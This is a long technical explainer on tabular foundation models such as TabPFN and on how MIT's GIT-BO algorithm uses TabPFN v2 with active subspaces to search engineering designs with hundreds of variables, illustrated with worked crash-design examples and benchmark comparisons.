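A table of crash simulations probably differs from most tables generated from causal diagrams, in which columns often influence each other. The engineer sets each design variable separately, so rail thickness does not depend on beam thickness.

Each training run used around 130 million synthetic tables and took two weeks on eight consumer GPUs. The tables had at most 2,048 visible rows and 160 columns, and most had fewer than 25 columns. A table for a car with 300 design variables would have more columns than any table in the training data.

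The network's structure also changed. The first TabPFN turned each row into a single list of numbers before comparing rows. By default, v2 keeps a separate list for every pair of columns in each row. It updates these lists with attention, a weighted average whose weights the network calculates from the data. Each layer first averages across a row, which can combine rail thickness with crumple-zone length, and then down a column, which compares one design with the others. The computation grows with the square of the number of rows, so doubling the rows roughly quadruples it, compared with an eightfold increase for a Gaussian process.

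Hollmann and colleagues tested v2 on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets, with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They rescaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. For regression, v2 averaged 0.923 with its default settings, while CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, averaged 0.875 after four hours of tuning. For classification, the scores were 0.939 and 0.822. On average, v2 trained and predicted in 4.8 seconds for regression and 2.8 seconds for classification, which the paper reports as speedups of 3,000 and 5,140 times over the four hours. The "seconds" in the July 2026 news reports may come from timings like these, but these timings cover the predictions for one table, and a search needs new predictions after every test.

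The advantage was smaller against AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models. With default settings, v2 beat AutoGluon on classification even when AutoGluon had four hours to run. On regression, the task that matters for a surrogate, the group needed a tuned combination of several TabPFN models to beat it, which took at least 300 seconds. The group also expected tree-based methods to do better on regression problems where the result jumps sharply.

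### One prediction, step by step

Suppose the engineer in the earlier example tests design B and gets a score of 11.5. The engineer has now tested five designs, but not design A.

| Design | Rail thickness (mm) | Beam thickness (mm) | Crumple zone (mm) | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 550 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 620 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 480 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 700 | 8.3 |
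| B | 1.2 | 1.1 | 760 | 11.5 |
| A | 2.5 | 1.6 | 640 | ? |

The software first rescales each column by subtracting its average across the five tested designs and dividing by its standard deviation. Rail thickness averages 2.02 mm with a standard deviation of 0.59 mm, so A's 2.5 mm becomes 0.81. A's beam thickness becomes −0.57 and its crumple zone becomes 0.18. The software rescales the scores the same way.

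All six rows then pass through the network together. For design A the network outputs a probability for each of about 5,000 ranges of scores, which the software converts back to the original scale. (The developers set the borders so that each range held an equal share of the results in the synthetic tables.) Five ranges with invented probabilities are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Score | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 | 10 to 11 | 11 to 12 |
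|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 10% |

Using the midpoint of each range gives a predicted mean of 9.65 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The upper confidence bound from the earlier example would then give design A a score of about 12.0.

The full list of probabilities can also have more than one peak. If rails like these sometimes fold neatly and sometimes buckle, the likely scores might cluster around 7 and around 11, and the output can show both peaks. An ordinary Gaussian process always gives a single peak for each design.

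Making a prediction doesn't change the network's weights, which are about 11 million numbers in the regression version. If the engineer tests design A and gets 10.2, that result becomes a sixth row with a known score, and the same weights process the longer table next time. Predicting from examples in the input while the weights stay fixed is called in-context learning.

The model's prediction for an untested row depends on that row and the tested rows, but not on other untested rows. The engineer can therefore submit thousands of candidate designs in one batch without changing the prediction for any of them. The software can also store its calculations for the tested rows and reuse them for later batches until a new test result is added.

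### The comparison with ChatGPT

MIT News' phrase "ChatGPT for spreadsheets" has some basis. ChatGPT and TabPFN both use transformers that developers train in advance and then apply to many tasks. Both also use in-context learning. ChatGPT can produce a new answer that follows the pattern of a few worked examples in its prompt, and TabPFN does something similar with the rows of a table.

However, they work on very different data. TabPFN v2's training tables contained no text, and its input is a grid of values with no column headings. Rescaling also removes the units. In the example, the network receives 0.18 for A's crumple zone, and it would receive the same number if the column held outdoor temperatures with the same pattern. Google Research's *Introducing TabFM*, which presents a rival model, points out that swapping two rows or columns doesn't change a table's meaning, whereas language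 models process text as an ordered sequence. TabPFN v2 is still slightly sensitive to column order, so by default its software shuffles the columns, runs the network several times and averages the predictions.

The July reports are less accurate in describing TabPFN v2 as an AI that reads Excel tables as a person would. An engineer reading the example table would use the headings. They would know that a crumple zone absorbs energy in a crash, and might doubt that 1.2 mm rails could produce the safest car. The model has only the numbers in the table and the patterns from its synthetic training data. It also can't open an Excel workbook, so somebody has to export a plain table first, with one row per design. If a cell contains a formula that calculates the car's weight from the thicknesses, TabPFN gets the calculated weight but not the formula.

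Language models that work on spreadsheet files can read headings, follow formulas from cell to cell and write code that edits the workbook, but they are much weaker at predicting a missing number directly from the rows. Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave a leading language model whole tables as text and had it predict classes in a single pass, without tools. Of nine methods tested on versions of 31 datasets with different numbers of columns, only the language model became less accurate as columns were added. Neither the text format nor the way the model splits up numbers explained the failure, and Czarnecki leaves the cause open.

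That experiment excluded tools, but a language model that can run code could call TabPFN. Specialized training may also help language models, but in Huang's one direct comparison (*Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, 2026), Google's TabFM predicted changes in companies' earnings more accurately than a language model fine-tuned for the task, and used less computing.

Some newer table models do use words. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from Prior Labs, the company that Hollmann and two others founded to develop TabPFN, describes a paid version that processes columns of free text directly. This helps with tables that contain product names or notes, but adds little when every column holds a thickness or a length.

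### Known weaknesses

More data doesn't always remove a PFN's errors. In *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Nagler (2023) tested the first TabPFN with more rows than its training maximum of 1,023, using 500 datasets simulated from a known formula with five variables. Variance, the part of the error that depends on which rows happen to be in the table, kept shrinking in proportion to the number of rows. Bias, the part that remains after averaging over many such tables, fell until about 1,000 rows and then stayed roughly level.

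Nagler traced this to attention. For the bias to vanish across a wide range of problems, a prediction must eventually depend only on rows very close to the row being predicted. Attention gives distant rows less weight but never zero. When Nagler removed all but the nearest rows before each prediction, the bias kept falling past 1,000 rows, though the variance was slightly higher.

This matters less for engineering design than for most other uses, because a search with a few hundred expensive tests rarely reaches 1,000 rows. The remedy would also be hard to apply with 100 variables, because an untested design would often have no close neighbours in the table. Other researchers have since found related problems in medical and economic statistics. *SelectPFN*, a paper from October 2026, cites a proof by Melnychuk and colleagues that a PFN's estimate of a treatment's effect can fail to approach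 the true value as more data are added.

The prior is a bigger concern when the table is small. The proof by Müller and colleagues covers tables that resemble the synthetic ones. If the real problem is of a kind that is very rare under the prior, both the predicted mean and the standard deviation can be wrong, and a few hundred rows may not correct them. If the standard deviation is too small, a search that uses the upper confidence bound would skip designs worth testing. An engineer can change the prior on a Gaussian process's length-scales in a line of code, but changing TabPFN's prior means retraining the network. Hollmann and colleagues did show that fine-tuning on related tables can help, at least for simple sine curves.

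Evidence on wide tables is mixed. Hollmann and colleagues split their test datasets into three groups by number of columns, and v2 outperformed other methods in each group. They warned against assuming that this would hold beyond 500 columns. *Beyond IID* (2026), a broader benchmark by Purucker and colleagues, included harder kinds of data. According to Prior Labs' summary, even the best table models of the time did worse than well-tuned conventional ones on tables with many columns or many rows. They also did worse when the rows to predict came from a later period than the known rows or from a different group, such as a new hospital.

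A design search may have a similar problem. Most benchmarks hide rows at random, so the hidden rows resemble the visible ones. A search picks new designs for their high predicted scores, and those designs can differ greatly from any in the table.

Results also vary by field. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets. Table models were the most accurate family overall, but decision trees and tuned conventional neural networks were highly competitive and often performed better when computing time was limited.

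### TabPFN-2.5 and the models of 2026

Developers have raised the size limits quickly since v2.

| Version | Released | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 or 1,000 | 200 or 20,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

Each model's developers recommend it for tables of these sizes or have tested it on them, but the software may accept larger tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that this version matched in a single run the accuracy that AutoGluon reached in four hours. The version's developers included Rosen Yu, the first author of GIT-BO. Prior Labs later raised the version's row limit to 100,000.

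Prior Labs changed the network's structure in *TabPFN-3* (2026) because keeping separate numbers for each part of every row had become too slow for large tables. The new network summarizes each column, then compresses each row into a single list of numbers, and then compares rows. This made it up to 20 times faster than TabPFN-2.5. The limit most relevant to engineering design is the one for short, wide tables, which can have 1,000 rows and up to 20,000 columns. TabPFN-3.5 kept the general structure but grew to 220 million weights, about 20 times as many as TabPFN v2. Its developers also added more realistic wide tables to the synthetic data.

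The standard comparison is now TabArena, a set of 51 datasets, 13 of them for regression. It ranks models by Elo rating, the system used for chess players, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times for every loss. Prior Labs published these ratings in September 2026:

| Model | All datasets | Regression only |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 | 2,103 |
| TabFM (Google) | 1,780 | 1,975 |
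| EXAONE-Tabular | 1,747 | 1,868 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,631 | 1,784 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 1,579 | 1,723 |
| CatBoost, tuned and combined | 1,394 | 1,479 |

By these ratings, TabPFN-3.5 should beat TabPFN-3 about four times out of five. The gap between TabPFN-3.5 and TabFM is less certain, because their margins of error overlap. TabPFN v2, the version GIT-BO uses, no longer appears in this comparison.

NVIDIA (2026) announced a competing model, Kumo Tabular, at the end of September. In November, Kong (2026) reported in *Mitra-v2* that Amazon's new model led all single models on TabArena. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on another model, gives the November standings for 99 methods, with Kumo Tabular, TabPFN-3.5, TabFM, Mitra-v2, EXAONE-Tabular and a model called Causilo in a leading group ahead of TabPFN-3.

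An engineer could replace v2 with one of these models in a search, but more accurate predictions don't guarantee a better search, as Doumont and colleagues found with their linear models. Even the smallest TabArena datasets also have about 500 training rows, while GIT-BO starts with 200.

Licensing may also limit the choice. Anyone can download TabPFN-3.5 for research or try it out on company data, but the free licence forbids using its predictions in commercial decisions. A carmaker would have to pay for a commercial licence to use it to choose a real bumper beam.

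## Table models applied to engineering data, 2023 to 2026

In *PFNs4BO*, Müller, Feurer and colleagues (2023), at the University of Freiburg and elsewhere, kept the usual loop of Bayesian optimization but replaced the Gaussian process with a PFN. Earlier attempts to guide a search with a PFN had covered only simple test formulas. Their tests tuned machine-learning models, but the network they released became the starting point for MIT's work on engineering design.

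### What PFNs4BO gained

The group trained networks on synthetic tables from three priors. The simplest was a Gaussian process with fixed length-scales, which let them check the network against the exact answer. Another used random neural networks. The most successful imitated HEBO, a search program that used Gaussian processes and had won an international competition. For each synthetic table, the computer drew a length-scale for every variable, a scale for the results and a noise level, then a random function with those settings. The final version, HEBO+, added columns that had no effect on the result, so the network learned that some variables don't matter.

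To choose the next design, the computer scored a large random batch of candidates by expected improvement. It then adjusted the best ones to increase their scores, using gradients calculated from the network, as GIT-BO also does.

The PFN's choices were about as good as those of a Gaussian process built on the same prior. In a test on 1,000 synthetic problems with 10 variables each, the two tied on 660 problems after 50 evaluations, the PFN won 171 and the Gaussian process won 169. The PFN's advantages are its speed and a prior that is easier to extend.

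For example, users can tell the network where they expect the best settings to be and how confident they are. These hints clearly improved the search on a benchmark of 18 neural-network tuning tasks. But the group based the hints on where the best settings in those tasks actually were, so users who have to guess should expect a smaller benefit.

Across 105 tuning tasks with 50 evaluations each, the HEBO+ network beat the competing methods on two benchmarks. On the third, it matched HEBO or did slightly worse when it started from a standard spread of designs. The network that Müller and colleagues released accepts only 18 variables.

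### Sorting good designs from bad ones

Picard and Ahmed (2024), in *Fast and Accurate Zero-Training Classification for Tabular Engineering Data*, tested whether a network trained only on synthetic tables could classify designs for airfoils, beams and bicycles. They used the first TabPFN, which can only sort rows into classes, so the task in each of their eight datasets is to predict whether a design meets certain requirements. They compared TabPFN with seven alternatives, including two settings of AutoGluon and two versions of XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees.

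Accuracy can be misleading here. In one dataset only 2 percent of the welded beams are acceptable, so a model that rejects every beam is right 98 percent of the time. Picard and Ahmed therefore used the F1 score, which for two classes is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit is a good design that the model accepts. Correct rejections don't count, so the model that rejects everything scores zero.

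They repeated the comparison on 1,760 training sets of different sizes. TabPFN had the best average rank for F1, at 2.65, with AutoGluon's slower setting close behind at 2.70. The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter to most engineers. TabPFN was also the fastest on average, just ahead of XGBoost with default settings, while AutoGluon's slower setting was always the slowest.

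They also measured how much data each method needed to reach 90 percent of the best F1 score achieved by any method. Suppose there are 1,000 designs and the first method to reach that level needs 200. A method that needs 400 leaves 600 designs unused, compared with 800 for the first, so its data efficiency is 75 percent. A method that never reaches that level scores zero.

| Dataset | Variables | Training designs | TabPFN | AutoGluon, slower setting |
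|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoils, two classes | 100 | 886 | 95.6% | 78.3% |
| Airfoils, four classes | 100 | 886 | 85.5% | 53.7% |
| Bicycle frames, valid shape | 39 | 3,609 | 7.0% | 91.8% |
| Bicycle frames, load tests | 39 | 3,236 | 52.4% | 96.0% |
| Solar heat exchanger | 2 | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Three-bar truss | 6 | 1,000 | 96.5% | 82.2% |
| Welded beam | 4 | 2,000 | 100.0% | 1.0% |
| Welded beam, more good designs | 4 | 2,500 | 99.6% | 91.1% |
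| Average | | | 79.4% | 73.9% |

TabPFN leads on average only because of one dataset. Without the first welded-beam row, AutoGluon averages 84 percent and TabPFN 77 percent. TabPFN still did better on most of the datasets, but it needed far more data than AutoGluon for the bicycle frames.

On the welded beams, every method also did poorly when it had very few acceptable designs to learn from. With 200 designs, about four of them acceptable, TabPFN's F1 score was 0.09 and no method exceeded 0.11. With 1,000 designs, TabPFN scored 0.58 and AutoGluon 0.38.

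### Designs that must meet several requirements

A carmaker may want the lightest car that passes every crash requirement. Each requirement is a constraint. With ten constraints, every evaluation returns the weight and ten other measurements, so the table has eleven result columns instead of one.

The search then has to predict whether an untested design will meet each constraint. Suppose a crash dummy's ribs may be pushed in by at most 32 mm, and the surrogate predicts 30 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The limit is one standard deviation above the prediction, so the design has an 84 percent chance of meeting it. A common acquisition function, constrained expected improvement, multiplies the expected improvement by all these chances:

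score = expected improvement × P₁ × P₂ × … × P_G

G is the number of constraints. A design predicted to save 3 kg, with chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 of meeting three constraints, scores 1.08. A design predicted to save 1.5 kg, with a 0.95 chance of meeting each constraint, scores 1.29, so the search tests the second design.

Each result column normally needs its own Gaussian process, because the length-scales of a Gaussian process describe only one function. For example, the thickness of the car's floor might strongly affect the weight but hardly affect the dummy's ribs. A problem with one objective and ten constraints therefore needs eleven Gaussian processes, and the computer refits all of them after every test.

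In *Fast and accurate Bayesian optimization with pre-trained transformers for constrained engineering problems*, Yu, Picard and Ahmed (2025) replaced them all with the PFNs4BO network. The network has no length-scales to fit, so the same weights can process every result column. Their method makes eleven tables with the same designs but different results, stacks them into one batch and gets all the predictions in a single pass.

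They tested this on 15 problems, six mathematical and nine from engineering, including a pressure vessel, a heat exchanger and a car in a side impact. One formula came in three sizes, which made 17 test cases. Each method ran 50 searches per case, with 200 rounds per search, on an ordinary processor without a GPU. These are the average times for one search:

| Treatment of constraints | Gaussian processes | PFN | Speedup |
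|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained expected improvement | 647.9 s | 55.8 s | 11.6 |
| The same, relaxed near the limits | 590.8 s | 55.8 s | 10.6 |
| Penalty | 36.5 s | 17.8 s | 2.1 |

The relaxed version counts any chance above 50 percent of meeting a constraint as certain, because the best design often lies right at a limit. The penalty method worsens a design's result in proportion to the square of each violation, so it needs only one surrogate. When the PFN and Gaussian-process searches each used one surrogate, the PFN search was only about twice as fast. Most of the tenfold speedup therefore comes from avoiding a separate Gaussian process for each constraint. Some may also come from how the searches chose candidates, since the PFN searches took the best of a large batch, while the Gaussian-process searches further optimized the score.

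The PFN with constrained expected improvement also ranked first for design quality, with the best median result on all nine engineering problems. On the heat exchanger, all 50 of its searches found a design that met every constraint, compared with 40 or 41 for the Gaussian processes using the same two scores.

The PFN did worse on the Ackley function, a formula with many small dips that can trap a search. The relaxed Gaussian-process method found designs 60 percent better with 6 variables and 68 percent better with 10. With 10 variables, though, only 39 of its 50 searches found any design that met the constraints, compared with 47 for the PFN. Yu and colleagues still recommend Gaussian processes for problems with more than 18 variables and for those very different from the PFN's training data.

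The time saved, about ten minutes over 200 rounds, is small compared with the 36 to 160 hours that a real crash simulation takes, according to a Ford figure that Yu and colleagues cite. Their own tests used formulas instead of a simulator. The appendix to a preprint with the same title (Yu, Picard and Ahmed, 2024) gives the formula for every problem. The weight of the car, for example, is a constant plus six of the problem's eleven variables, each multiplied by a fixed number.

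The speed matters more when a person is waiting for the next suggestion. The PFN also often found better designs in the same number of evaluations, but the comparison included no Gaussian-process method designed for large constrained problems, such as SCBO from 2021.

### Choosing training tables that resemble engineering data

The bicycle frames raised the question of whether the synthetic training tables were too unlike engineering data. Regenwetter, Yu and colleagues investigated this in *Engineering Regression Without Real-Data Training* (March 2026). They collected 83 real datasets with numerical results, and three experts classified 35 of them as engineering data. These cover subjects such as concrete strength, aerodynamic drag and ship hulls. Eight come from the 2025 work on constraints.

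To compare whole datasets, the group ran each through TabPFN-2.5 and averaged the network's internal numbers across all the rows, which gave 192 numbers per dataset. A separate model used these numbers to distinguish engineering data from other real data with 65.8 percent accuracy, and from synthetic data with 96.8 percent accuracy. The synthetic tables came from the published generator of another table model, TabICL, not from TabPFN-2.5's own training set.

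The group then adapted TabPFN-2.5 as follows:

1. Generate 10,000 synthetic datasets.
2. Train a model to tell 250 of them from 70 percent of the engineering datasets.
3. Apply it to the other 9,750 and keep the 200 that look most like engineering data.
4. Train TabPFN-2.5 further on those 200, going through them five times.

The real datasets were used to select the synthetic ones but not to train the network. The selected tables were more like engineering data, but a model could still distinguish the two with 88.9 percent accuracy.

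The adapted network was more accurate than the original on 29 of the 35 engineering datasets and than AutoGluon on 27. On average, the original needed 1.75 times as much data to match the adapted network's accuracy, and AutoGluon needed 4.44 times as much. A few very large ratios can raise such averages. Regenwetter and colleagues also report that accuracy fell substantially on some datasets.

The paper calls the adapted network the state of the art for engineering tables, but compares it only with the original TabPFN-2.5 and AutoGluon. The paper doesn't test a Gaussian process or use the network in a search.

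### Proposing new designs

A table model can also suggest designs worth testing. *GenPFN* (Bagazinski, Picard and Ahmed, November 2026) did this with the first version of TabPFN. The engineer labels each tested design as desired or undesired. The computer picks two desired designs and starts from a random point between them. It makes 100 small changes, each with some random noise. Whenever TabPFN gives the design less than a 50 percent chance of being desired, the computer also moves it in the direction that raises that chance fastest. The engineer then evaluates the finished design.

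The most striking result was for ship sterns, which have to leave room for a propeller. Only 1.4 percent of randomly sampled designs left that room, compared with 99.3 percent of GenPFN's. If each evaluation takes a day, an engineer who needs ten suitable sterns could find them in about ten days with GenPFN, instead of two years with random sampling.

Bagazinski and colleagues also tested whether the new designs help train other models. On 14 problems with up to 44 variables, adding these designs to the table reduced AutoGluon's squared error by 62.1 percent. Some of the improvement comes simply from having more data, because the comparison was with the original, smaller table and the added designs came with real evaluations.

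### Tests in other fields

Researchers elsewhere have mainly used table models for prediction. Prior Labs lists studies of concrete mixes, cracks in high-strength concrete and the severity of electric-vehicle crashes, in which TabPFN often did better than the alternatives. Since Prior Labs develops TabPFN, its list probably favours successes. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies TabPFN-3 and 3.5 to energetic materials, which include explosives and propellants. The models took a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost.

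Data on some materials has to be converted into a table first. A crystal, for example, has a three-dimensional structure, not a fixed set of columns. *In context learning Foundation models for Materials Property Prediction with Small datasets* (2026) describes two ways to produce the columns. One calculates them from the chemical composition, and the other takes them from a second neural network trained on crystal structures. TabPFN then predicts the material's property from those columns.

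Repeated tests may also cause difficulty. An engineer might crash three identical cars to average out the noise, which produces three rows with the same settings but different results. *When Repeated Measurements Hurt Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) identifies such repetition as a weakness and examines it in six models, including TabPFN-3.5. A deterministic simulator avoids this problem because it gives the same result every time.

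### Gaussian processes on small tables

Picard and Ahmed worked on all four of the MIT studies described here, so independent tests are especially useful. At the University of California, Irvine, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with Gaussian processes in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*. They used default settings for both, though the Gaussian-process software was their own.

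The table below shows some of their results with low noise. The error is relative to the spread of the true results, so a model that always predicts the average has an error of about 1. The times include fitting the model, where needed, and predicting results for 5,000 designs.

| Problem | Variables | Known rows | Gaussian process error | TabPFN-2.5 error | Gaussian process time | TabPFN-2.5 time, GPU | TabPFN-2.5 time, no GPU |
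|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft wing weight | 10 | 100 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 1.1 s | 1.4 s | 22 s |
| Griewank | 10 | 100 | 0.011 | 0.512 | 1.2 s | 1.4 s | 19 s |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 100 | 0.459 | 0.379 | 1.1 s | 1.4 s | 19 s |
| Ackley | 40 | 400 | 0.298 | 0.416 | 18 s | 3.2 s | 63 s |
| Ackley | 40 | 1,600 | 0.243 | 0.230 | 467 s | 4.8 s | 119 s |
| Dixon–Price | 40 | 1,600 | 0.431 | 0.231 | 867 s | 4.8 s | 117 s |

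The Gaussian process was often more accurate than TabPFN when data were scarce. It was far more accurate when its assumptions suited the function, as with Griewank. TabPFN was generally more accurate on complicated functions with more rows of data. On the 40-variable Ackley function, for example, it was less accurate than the Gaussian process with 400 rows but slightly more accurate with 1,600.

TabPFN's speed advantage also depends on table size and hardware. With 100 rows and 10 variables, the Gaussian process was slightly faster even when TabPFN ran on a GPU, and almost 20 times faster when it didn't. With 1,600 rows and 40 variables, TabPFN was about 100 times faster or more on a GPU, but only four to seven times faster without one.

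A search also needs a reliable estimate of uncertainty. In a buckling problem with only 40 rows, the Gaussian process made more accurate predictions, but its 95 percent ranges were so narrow that the true results often fell far outside them. TabPFN's ranges were about 15 times as wide and almost always contained the true result. On the wing, TabPFN's ranges were wider than necessary.

Johnson and colleagues always gave the models at least 10 rows per variable, but a search over 100 variables that starts with 200 designs has only two rows per variable. The PFN searches in this section also had at most 18 variables, and none used a crash simulator. Yu's 2025 MIT thesis, *Constrained and High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Transformers*, includes both the work on constraints and GIT-BO, which searches among hundreds of variables.

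## How the MIT algorithm works, step by step

TabPFN v2 accepts up to 500 columns, so in principle it could act as the surrogate for a car with 300 design variables. Yu and colleagues asked whether such a model, with its weights unchanged, is enough by itself or also needs a classical search strategy. GIT-BO, short for Gradient-Informed Bayesian Optimization using TabPFN, is based on the view that the search strategy is needed.

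For smaller problems, the model alone may be enough. *Zero-shot Bayesian optimization with TabPFN*, a paper on Amazon's research site, used TabPFN v2 as the surrogate for tuning machine-learning models with up to 39 settings. The model was competitive with transformers trained specifically for this kind of search. However, up to 36 of the 39 settings applied only when other settings had certain values.

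Yu and colleagues expected problems using TabPFN v2 with hundreds of variables. Other groups had found that it predicts less well when a table has very many columns, and unlike SAASBO, it has no length-scales that can switch off unimportant variables.

The group wanted to narrow the search without training anything, which ruled out autoencoders, neural networks that must be trained to compress each design into a few numbers. The group could use TuRBO's box, but it was less useful because without length-scales all its sides have to be equal. Active subspaces need only slopes, which TabPFN can supply. In the group's own comparison, TabPFN searched better with a box than alone, and better still with an active subspace.

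### One round of GIT-BO

GIT-BO first tests 200 designs drawn by Latin hypercube sampling. It then repeats these steps:

1. Give TabPFN v2 the table of tested designs and a large batch of untested ones, and get a predicted mean and variance for each untested design.
2. Calculate the slopes of the predicted mean at the untested designs.
3. Combine the slopes into a matrix, H, and find the 10 directions along which the prediction changes most.
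4. Draw a second batch of designs, which differ from the average tested design only along those 10 directions.
5. Predict the results of the second batch and pick the design with the highest upper confidence bound.
6. Test that design and add it to the table.

The first batch comes from a Sobol sequence, a list of points that fills a space more evenly than random draws do. The tested and untested designs together can't exceed 10,000 rows, so the first round has room for 9,800 candidates. The algorithm uses this batch only to measure slopes, and it always chooses the design to simulate from the second batch.

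### Slopes from the network

TabPFN can compute slopes much faster than a crash simulator because every calculation inside it follows a known formula. Its output probabilities, and therefore its predicted mean, change smoothly as the design changes.

The computer gets the slopes by backpropagation, which works backward from the output, layer by layer, and calculates how strongly each input affects it. Developers normally use backpropagation to adjust a network's weights during training. GIT-BO leaves the weights alone and calculates the slopes with respect to the design variables:

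g(x) = (∂μ/∂x₁, ∂μ/∂x₂, …, ∂μ/∂x_D)

Here μ is the predicted mean for design x, and D is the number of variables. One backward pass can give all D slopes for every design in the batch. The prediction for one untested design doesn't depend on the others, so the computer can add up all the predicted means and take the slopes of the sum.

The standard TabPFN v2 software didn't allow this because it handled some steps with NumPy, a numerical library that doesn't record the operations that backpropagation must retrace. Yu and colleagues rewrote those steps in PyTorch, which records them. They also ran the network once per prediction instead of averaging eight runs, the software's default. This was faster but somewhat less accurate. It also means the order in which an engineer lists the variables can slightly affect the search, an effect that averaging reduces.

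### The matrix H, worked by hand

H is the average, over the first batch, of the slopes multiplied in pairs:

H = E[g(x) g(x)ᵀ]

This is the matrix from the earlier example with 100 car panels. In the original method, which Constantine, Dow and Wang described in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (2013), the slopes come from the simulator itself. They note that an engineer with no prior knowledge of the function needs at least as many sets of slopes as there are variables. For 300 variables, that means at least 300 sets from the simulator. GIT-BO can get thousands from TabPFN in every round.

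Take a car with three design variables: the thicknesses of the rails, the bumper beam and the roof panel. Each can be anything from 1 to 3 mm, and the software rescales that range to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the batch has only two designs. At the first, TabPFN's slopes are (4, 0, 0), so the predicted score rises by 0.4 points for each tenth of the rails' range and doesn't react to the beam or the roof. At the second, the slopes are (2, 2, 0). Multiplying in pairs and averaging gives H:

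| | Rails | Beam | Roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rails | (4×4 + 2×2) / 2 = 10 | (4×0 + 2×2) / 2 = 2 | 0 |
| Beam | (0×4 + 2×2) / 2 = 2 | (0×0 + 2×2) / 2 = 2 | 0 |
| Roof | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The roof contributes an eigenvalue of 0. The other two eigenvalues solve

λ² − 12λ + 16 = 0

which gives λ = 6 ± √20, or about 10.5 and 1.5. The direction that belongs to 10.5 is (0.97, 0.23, 0). To check this, calculate the slopes along it. They are 4 × 0.97 = 3.89 at the first design and 2 × 0.97 + 2 × 0.23 = 2.41 at the second, and the average of their squares is 10.5. The eigenvalues add up to 12, so this direction carries about 87 percent of the total.

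The predicted safety score therefore depends mostly on a weighted mix of rail and beam thickness, with the rails counting about four times as much as the beam, and not at all on the roof panel. Most of the remaining variation in the score lies along the direction (−0.23, 0.97, 0), which corresponds to thickening the beam while slightly thinning the rails.

A combination of variables can reveal more than a ranking of single variables. Constantine and colleagues give the function exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂) as an example. A ranking puts x₁ first and x₂ second, but doesn't show that the result stays the same when x₁ rises by 0.3 and x₂ falls by 0.7. The slopes at any single point are enough to find that direction. MIT News describes GIT-BO as estimating which variables "or combinations of variables" most influence the outcome. "Combinations" is more accurate, because each direction usually has a weight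 for all 300 variables.

H shows which directions matter but not which way along them is better. Slopes of (−4, 0, 0) would have given the same matrix as (4, 0, 0), so GIT-BO has to try designs on both sides.

The result also depends on the limits the engineer sets. If the rails could range from 1 to 5 mm instead of 1 to 3 mm, with the same change per millimetre, the rescaled slope would double and the rails' entry in H would quadruple. An engineer who allows a very wide range for an unimportant variable can make it look important.

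Averaging over the whole space can also hide a direction that matters only for the best designs. Suppose roof thickness affects the score only once the rails are almost ideal. Few designs in the batch will have such rails, so the slope of the score with respect to roof thickness will be near zero for almost every design. Constantine and colleagues warn that if a function varies only in a small part of the space, sampled slopes may not reveal the true directions.

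### Candidates around the average design

The 10 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues become the columns of a matrix V_r, where r = 10. The computer then generates each candidate as

x = x_ref + V_r z

where z is a list of 10 random numbers, each uniform between −1 and 1, and x_ref is the average of all the designs tested so far. The formula resembles REMBO's x = A y, but REMBO fills A with random numbers once, while GIT-BO recalculates V_r after every test. If it kept the same 10 directions, the search could never leave the slice that they and the starting average define.

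In the example with three thicknesses, suppose that r is 1 and the average design has 2 mm everywhere:

| z | Rails | Beam | Roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1.22 mm | 1.82 mm | 2.00 mm |
| 0 | 2.00 mm | 2.00 mm | 2.00 mm |
| 0.4 | 2.78 mm | 2.18 mm | 2.00 mm |

At z = 0.8 the rails would be 3.56 mm thick, above the 3 mm limit. The program has to bring the thickness back into range before the design can be tested, for instance by setting it to the nearest limit, as REMBO does.

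Yu and colleagues used r = 10 for every problem to avoid tuning it. An alternative is to keep just enough directions to reach a set share of the total, such as 95 percent, which would mean two directions in the example. In the group's tests where only two or three of 100 or 200 variables affected the result, the 95 percent rule settled on the right number of directions after about 50 rounds.

TuRBO and BAxUS centre their search on the best design so far. GIT-BO uses the average instead, which led to better results on six test problems. Yu and colleagues suggest that the average is less likely to trap the search near a mediocre design and keeps candidates close to many tested designs, where TabPFN should be most reliable.

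The average moves slowly, though. Latin hypercube sampling starts it very near the middle of every range, and each new design then has the same weight as each of the 200 starting designs, however good its score. If every new design had rails at 0.9 of their range, the average for the rails would be 0.58 after 50 rounds, 0.70 after 200 and 0.79 after 500.

The formula also limits how far a candidate can be from the average. With every variable rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance is at most √10, or about 3.2, because z has only 10 numbers. With 300 variables, a typical candidate differs from the average by about 10 percent of the range in each variable, compared with 29 percent for a design drawn at random. The design with every panel at its thinnest is 8.7 from the middle of the design space. Even if every round moved the average as far as possible toward that design, the search would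 cover only about 7.1 in 500 rounds, so a search that follows the published formula exactly could never test it.

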